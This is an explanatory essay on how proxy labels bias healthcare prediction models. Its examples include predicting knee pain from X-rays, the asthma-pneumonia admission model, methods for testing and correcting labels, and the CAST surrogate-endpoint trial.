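Radiologists usually grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4, mainly by looking for bone spurs and a narrowed joint on an X-ray. Black patients tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, such as from stress, or the grade might miss painful damage. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations* by changing the label. They trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient reported, instead of the grade a radiologist would give.

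### Predicting pain instead of the radiologist's grade

The data came from a long-term study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the researchers trained the network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and set aside 11,320 observations of 1,295 others to check it. The label was a questionnaire score for each knee, where 100 means no pain. The network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for.

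The researchers calculated the average gap in pain between Black patients and others, then recalculated it for patients with equally severe osteoarthritis. According to slides published by the National Academies, the gap shrank by 9% when they measured severity by the radiologist's grade, and by 43% when they used the network's prediction. The prediction therefore explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). It also explained twice as much of the gap by income and 3.6 times as much by education.

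The network's only input was the X-ray, so whatever it used to predict pain must have been visible there. The result is not definitive, although Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes the research under the heading "A Definitive Answer". More than half of the racial gap in pain remained unexplained, and it could come from stress or from damage that X-rays don't show. Researchers have since found that neural networks can recognize a patient's race from X-rays of the chest or hand. If the same is true of knee X-rays, a network could learn that Black patients report more pain and raise its predictions for them without finding any damage.

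Pierson and colleagues found that the network's advantage depended on training it on patients of different races and incomes. This fits both explanations, because a network trained without Black patients can learn neither the kinds of damage more common in them nor a shortcut based on race. If the network predicted pain better than the grade does among Black patients alone, where recognizing race is no help, that would be stronger evidence that it had learned to detect the damage.

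Reported pain is also a proxy, although it reflects what the patient feels more directly than a radiologist's grade does. Two people with the same damage may report different levels of pain because of their mood, their painkillers or what they expect from a doctor. The network can only learn the average pain reported by people with similar X-rays, so these influences distort its predictions only if they are related to something visible in the image.

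The slides also show that the share of Black patients' knees eligible for surgery would double if eligibility among patients with severe pain were based on the network's measure instead of the grade. Whether surgery would benefit those patients is a separate question, as it was for care management.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical analysis from 2022, considers the study new because its algorithm was built to remedy a disparity, whereas earlier work had used algorithms to detect disparities. The machine learning was fairly ordinary. The repair depended on somebody having asked patients about their pain. According to the slides, every hospital has X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, but X-rays matched with patients' reports of pain are much harder to find.

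### Where gaps come from

The radiologist's grade seems to have missed part of what it was meant to measure. *Ground(less) Truth* distinguishes this kind of error from errors caused by an earlier decision that affected the outcome or who was observed. Those errors can arise even when every record is accurate.

| Source of the gap | Example | What developers would need |
|---|---|---|
| The record mismeasures the outcome | Spending stands in for a patient's need | A better measurement |
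| A decision changed the outcome | Intensive care saved a patient who would have died at home | An estimate of what would have happened otherwise |
| Only some people have a recorded outcome | Courts see new arrests only among defendants released on bail | Outcomes for the others, or an estimate of them |

The last two problems arise only if the decision can affect the outcome. For example, a judge who denies bail prevents the defendant from missing a court date, whereas guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar doesn't change the number.

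Developers also need to know whether the model should predict what happens if an action is taken or if it isn't. A school that offers tutoring to struggling students needs to know who would fail without it, while a bank needs to know who would repay a loan if it granted one. Past records contain the results of whatever the school or bank decided at the time, so a model trained to predict those results may not provide the prediction either one needs.

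Statistical methods can sometimes estimate the missing outcomes, provided the records contain the reasons for past decisions. Suppose doctors admit patients whose lips have turned blue but don't record this. Admitted patients will then die more often than other patients with similar records, and admission will appear harmful. *Ground(less) Truth* calls this confounding, and standard methods cannot fully correct it.

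Research on how people use predictive models has mostly avoided these problems. *Ground(less) Truth* reviewed 72 experiments in which people made decisions with a model's help. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the label was the same as the goal, that the person and the model had the same information, and that decisions didn't affect outcomes.

### Causes and effects of the goal

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) examines when a proxy distorts comparisons between groups. The answer depends on whether the proxy is an effect or a cause of the goal.

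Spending is an effect of illness, so it is an unbiased proxy in this sense if equally ill people in different groups spend the same, apart from chance. High blood pressure is a cause of stroke, so the test is reversed when a developer uses it as a proxy for death from stroke. People with the same blood pressure should be equally likely to die from stroke, whichever group they belong to. The proxy would fail this test if one group lived farther from hospitals and so died from stroke more often at the same blood pressure.

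Whether a second proxy is an effect or a cause of the goal also affects what a developer can conclude from it. Suppose a laboratory test detects an illness equally well in everyone. If Black and White patients with the same risk score have different test results, they also differ in the illness itself. Equal test results are weaker evidence that the illness is equal, because a noisy test can hide a real difference. If an unbiased proxy instead causes the goal, equal results on the proxy guarantee equal results on the goal, but unequal results don't prove that the goal differs.

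Making a model fairer as measured by a biased proxy can make it less fair in reality. In the clinic example, adding patients' addresses helped the model predict visits accurately for both groups, but the program then turned away sicker patients who lived far away.

These rules require the developer to know which proxy is unbiased, and the developer can't learn that from the data in the label column. Some of Mhasawade and colleagues' conclusions also depend on other assumptions, such as that two influences don't cancel each other out. Their diagrams are most useful for getting developers to state how they believe the label arose, so that a doctor or a claims clerk can challenge those beliefs.

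### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, the philosopher Eran Tal recounts a case involving Rich Caruana. In 1995, as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, Caruana worked on a team building models to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. His neural network predicted patient deaths with an AUROC of 0.86. Another model, trained on the same data, produced readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

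Doctors said the likely reason was that they often sent asthma patients directly to intensive care, knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Aggressive treatment there kept many of them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that had made them look safe.

The following invented figures show how this can happen:

| Patients | Usual care | Recorded death rate | Death rate if sent home |
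|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive care | 5% | 20% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary ward | 8% | 10% |

A model that learned the recorded rates perfectly would send the patients with asthma home first. Its predictions for them would be off by 15 percentage points, even if the hospital had counted every death correctly.

Tal calls this target specification bias, the difference between what a perfectly accurate label records and what decision-makers want to know. The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if everyone received the same care, but the records showed deaths under the care each patient received. Tal reserves the word "proxy" for labels that measure a different kind of thing from the goal, such as cost instead of illness. But recorded deaths stand in for deaths under equal care in much the same way, and the formula for the gap applies to both.

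More data from the same hospital would not have revealed the error, because its doctors would have kept treating asthma patients differently. Tal argues that checking whether the model performed equally well across groups would not have helped either. The team found the problem because one model had readable rules, and a doctor could see that one rule made no medical sense. Finding errors this way takes luck as well as knowledge, since a less surprising rule might have gone unnoticed.

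Tal recommends learning from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a cesium atom that nothing disturbs, a condition no laboratory can achieve. Scientists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from this ideal. For example, they vary the density of the atoms and calculate how fast the clock would run at zero density. The clock's stated accuracy includes the uncertainty of these estimates. Tal wants developers to report a medical model's accuracy in the same way, measured against what doctors want to know and with a margin for what remains unknown.

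This is harder in medicine than in physics. Physicists can vary the density of atoms and have a theory that predicts the effect. A hospital can't send a random half of its asthma patients home to see how many die. It could look for another hospital that treated such patients differently, but the two hospitals' patients might differ in other ways. For a decision like this one, the margin of error could be so wide that the prediction would be of little use. That margin would still be worth reporting, because an AUROC of 0.86 doesn't reflect it.

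### Testing a candidate label

The easiest test to run needs no data. *Ground(less) Truth* describes an "Oracle Test" in which developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly, then list what would still worry them. For the pneumonia model, a doctor might have asked why patients with asthma survived. If a sepsis alarm perfectly predicted when a patient would meet the formal criteria, developers would still worry that doctors want to treat hours earlier.

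A second test is to train a model on one label and check it against others. Child welfare agencies, for example, may record whether a family is reported again and whether a child enters foster care or goes to a hospital. If a model trained on repeat reports also predicts foster care placements and hospital visits, it is less likely to have learned a quirk of how people report families. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three care management models, each on a different label, and checked each model against all three labels.

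Comparing a proxy with other labels can reveal its faults only if the other labels don't share them. A hospital could check a model that predicts diabetes diagnoses against prescriptions for diabetes drugs and hospital stays for complications. But uninsured patients might have fewer of all three because they see doctors less often, so the labels would agree while missing the same people.

Developers should also compare groups at the same score, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over all patients. The groups can be defined by something other than race. In the clinic example, the relevant groups were people who lived near the clinic and people who lived far from it, and a comparison by race might have shown no difference.

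Measuring the goal better for a few people is more convincing than any of these tests. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend this when measuring it for everyone would cost too much. A sample too small to train a model can still be large enough to show whether the existing label is misleading. Suppose a model that predicts diagnosed diabetes gives 400 people the same risk score, and half of them are uninsured. The health service tests the blood of all 400 and finds diabetes in 30% of the uninsured people and 20% of the insured. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18. These 400 tests would be enough to show that the score understates the risk of uninsured people relative to insured people.

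The health service has to choose those 400 people at random from everyone with that score. If it used blood tests that doctors had already ordered, it would learn only about people whose doctors suspected diabetes. The celiac disease project failed for the same reason.

### A test that needs no better measurement

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a method that compares labels using a small sample of existing data. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them. The researchers train it on increasing numbers of patients from one group who have the same label, and estimate from its progress how many patients it needs to learn the group's patterns. They repeat this for another group. If the two numbers differ a lot, the label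 may be selecting different kinds of people from each group.

They tested the method on the care management data from the 2019 study, using 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White. When total cost defined high risk, the groups' scores differed by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). The scores are base-2 logarithms, so the estimated sample for one group was about 39% larger than for the other. When the number of chronic conditions defined high risk, the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). The method therefore supported the same label the original researchers favored, using 3% of the data.

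This is encouraging, but Gulamali and colleagues already knew which label was better in this case. AEquity doesn't use any information about the goal. Two groups could be equally hard to compress even though one was much sicker, and a good label could select different kinds of patients from each group because an illness takes different forms in them. Among low-risk patients, the groups differed significantly under all three labels, although the difference was smallest for chronic conditions.

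Another of their tests shows how the method could change a system's purpose. They used a national health survey to compare labels for death within different periods. The difference between Black and White people was smaller for death within five years (0.60) than for death within one year (1.00), so they chose the five-year label. But predicting death within five years is a different task from predicting it within one. A hospice looking for patients near the end of life needs the one-year label, even if it is harder to predict equally well for everyone.

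### When to leave an input out

A developer who has only a bad label can still choose the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that an additional input can worsen predictions of the goal, and their proof implies a simple rule for when it does.

Let f be the best possible prediction of the proxy with the additional input, and X the other inputs. Adding the input changes the mean squared error against the goal, Y*, by the average of

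Var(f | X) − 2 Cov(f, Y* | X)

The first term is how much the additional input spreads out the predictions for people who are otherwise alike. The second is twice how much the goal varies with those predictions. The error falls only if the second term is larger, which means that the goal must change, on average, by more than half as much as the prediction.

Suppose two people have the same record, but adding their districts to the model makes their predicted chances of arrest differ by 10 percentage points. The district improves the forecast of crime only if the two people's chances of offending differ by more than 5 points in the same direction. In the clinic example, adding the address changed the predictions by three visits per condition, although illness didn't vary with address, so the address could only make the forecast of illness worse. A small sample with better measurements would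 let a developer estimate whether an input improves or worsens the forecast.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested this on a synthetic version of the care management data. They trained two models to predict cost, one from 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic information, and the other from only the 128 inputs that described patients' current health. At every program size they tried, the model with fewer inputs selected more patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

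This supports the suggestion by Milliman's actuaries that leaving out past cost had made their models fairer. It isn't conclusive, because Zanger-Tishler and colleagues removed demographic information at the same time and used different patients. Their data also included the number of chronic conditions, so a hospital with the same records could simply have trained a model to predict that number.

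### Modeling the error

Another approach is to keep the input and use it to correct the label. Mikhaeil and colleagues do this for diabetes. According to research they cite, 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes don't have a diagnosis, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two groups have a diagnosis, and everyone in one group is uninsured while everyone in the other is insured. If nobody has a false diagnosis, the true rates are

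uninsured: 10% / (1 − 0.29) ≈ 14.1%

insured: 10% / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 11.9%

Their full model assumes that each person has an unobserved severity of diabetes, which depends on inputs such as age and weight. A person has the disease if the severity passes one threshold and receives a diagnosis if it passes a second, higher one. The second threshold is higher still for uninsured people, because they tend to see a doctor only when their symptoms are worse. The model is Bayesian, meaning that the researchers express their beliefs about unknown quantities as probabilities and update these with the data.

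A test of the Bayesian model used a national survey that had measured people's blood sugar whether or not they had a diabetes diagnosis. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes, and adding insurance status made their predictions worse. The Bayesian model's predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the blood tests.

How much higher the threshold is for uninsured people can't be estimated from the diagnosis data, so that figure has to come from elsewhere. The test was favorable because good estimates existed for the same country. If 40% of uninsured people with diabetes had no diagnosis, the true rate in the example would be 16.7% instead of 14.1%, but the labels would be the same. The model also assumes that nobody has a false diagnosis, though Mikhaeil and colleagues explain how to relax this assumption.

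Their other example uses simulated data on crime and arrests. The Bayesian model predicted crime better than ordinary models did, whether or not those models used the neighborhood as an input, and about as well as a model trained on crime itself. But the researchers had centered the Bayesian model's starting assumptions on the true values, which they knew because they had created the data. When they used wrong values instead, its accuracy fell. A wrong assumption about how neighborhood policing relates to crime also made its errors differ systematically between neighborhoods.

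When the right assumptions about the gap between a proxy and the true outcome are unknown, one recommendation is to try a range of them. If a hospital would select nearly the same patients under all the plausible assumptions, it can be more confident in the model. If the selection changes completely, it needs better data. An ordinary model also assumes that the gap is unrelated to the inputs, but it has no number the user can vary to test that assumption.

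When several imperfect labels are available, developers can also combine them. *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness* (Kraus and Kern, 2024) uses structural equation models, a standard tool in psychology. The models treat health as an unobserved quantity that affects several recorded measurements, such as blood sugar, blood pressure and the number of chronic diseases. A measurement gets more weight if it varies with the others.

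The method assumes that the measurements have in common the thing the developer wants to measure. If three of four measurements are types of spending, those three will correlate most strongly with each other, and the combined score will mainly reflect spending. Kraus and Kern also had to decide whether to fit one model to everyone or a separate one to each racial group. Separate models allow for a measurement that works better in one group, but their scaling removes average differences between groups. If Black patients really are sicker on average, as in the 2019 study, separate models would erase the difference the program should respond to. In Kraus and Kern's simulations, a single model gave smaller errors within groups and better-calibrated scores.

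### Drugs that fixed the heartbeat and raised deaths

Medical researchers dealt with a similar problem long before machine learning. Drug trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for an outcome patients care about but which takes longer to observe. For example, a trial may measure blood pressure because waiting for strokes would take years.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. They prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs prevented deaths. Patients first took a drug, and only those whose extra beats it suppressed could enter the main comparison. The researchers then randomly assigned them to continue with the drug or take a placebo.

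In 1989, the trial's investigators stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs had more than doubled the death rate among patients for whom they seemed to be working, judged by the surrogate.

Extra heartbeats did predict death, so a hospital could have used them to find patients at high risk. The mistake was to assume that a drug that suppressed the extra beats would also lower the risk. The drugs had other effects on the heart, and measuring the extra beats could not show the harm those effects caused.

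In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. Once researchers know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the outcome. Mhasawade and colleagues' test for a proxy that causes the goal has the same form, with groups of people in place of treatments, so they call such proxies "surrogate proxies."

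A label can be good enough for choosing patients but not for judging whether a program helps them. Past emergency visits may show who needs a care manager, but a fall in visits doesn't prove that patients are healthier.

Doctors still use surrogates, and some have held up well. Many kinds of drug that lower blood pressure have also prevented strokes, which is much better evidence for using blood pressure as a surrogate than its correlation with strokes. But a new drug could still have a harmful effect that blood pressure doesn't reveal. Similarly, a proxy that worked for an older tool could miss a harm caused by a new one.

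### Are ordinary validity checks enough?

Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argue that checking whether a label measures what it should is not sufficient. They propose a broader standard, "representational veracity", which concerns whether data still truthfully represent people at the time someone uses them. Reviewers would ask four things:

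- Can anyone reconstruct where the data came from and how they changed?
- Do the labels and categories still mean what users think they mean?
- Do the original permissions cover the new use?
- Can the people affected challenge that use?

Their main example is the care management algorithm. They claim that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure of how much care people use, so the model would have passed too. But the developers wanted to measure need, and could have found the problem with existing methods by testing cost against need instead of testing predictions against cost.

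Adebamowo and colleagues have a stronger point about the choice of goal. If a hospital openly wants to save money, a label that measures avoidable cost very well could pass a test of whether it captures that goal, even though many people would object to choosing patients this way. Jacobs and Wallach's concept of consequential validity partly addresses this problem, because it considers the effects of using a measurement. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether judging the goal is part of assessing validity or needs a separate review.

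Some other concerns have little to do with proxies. A vaccination record may show accurately who has had a vaccine. If a government collected it for public health and later used it for unrelated law enforcement, better measurement would not resolve objections to the new use. An ethics committee should consider such a case, but considering it wouldn't help a developer choose between cost and chronic conditions as a proxy.

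The article also discusses polygenic risk scores, which estimate a person's risk of disease from many genetic variants. Scores developed from people of European ancestry have been several times as accurate for them as for people of African ancestry, even when the code is correct and the original test results are sound. Adebamowo and colleagues present this gap as a failure of representation. An ordinary test in the population where doctors plan to use the score would also reveal it.

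The most practical part of the proposal is a list of ten questions for research reviewers. One asks whether a negative label could mean that nobody tested the patient, which was the problem with the depression label. Another asks whether the paper's strongest claim goes beyond what its weakest piece of data can support. Reviewers would use the full list only for studies that make certain claims, such as those about clinical use or differences between groups. Adebamowo and colleagues acknowledge that many review boards lack the expertise to answer such questions, and they report no test of whether the list helps reviewers catch bad proxies.

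They also suggest that a reviewer who finds a bad proxy should ask for a narrower claim, if the data support one, instead of rejecting the study. The developers of the back-pain tool could still have published their model, as long as they described it as predicting where physician assistants refer patients rather than which treatment works best.
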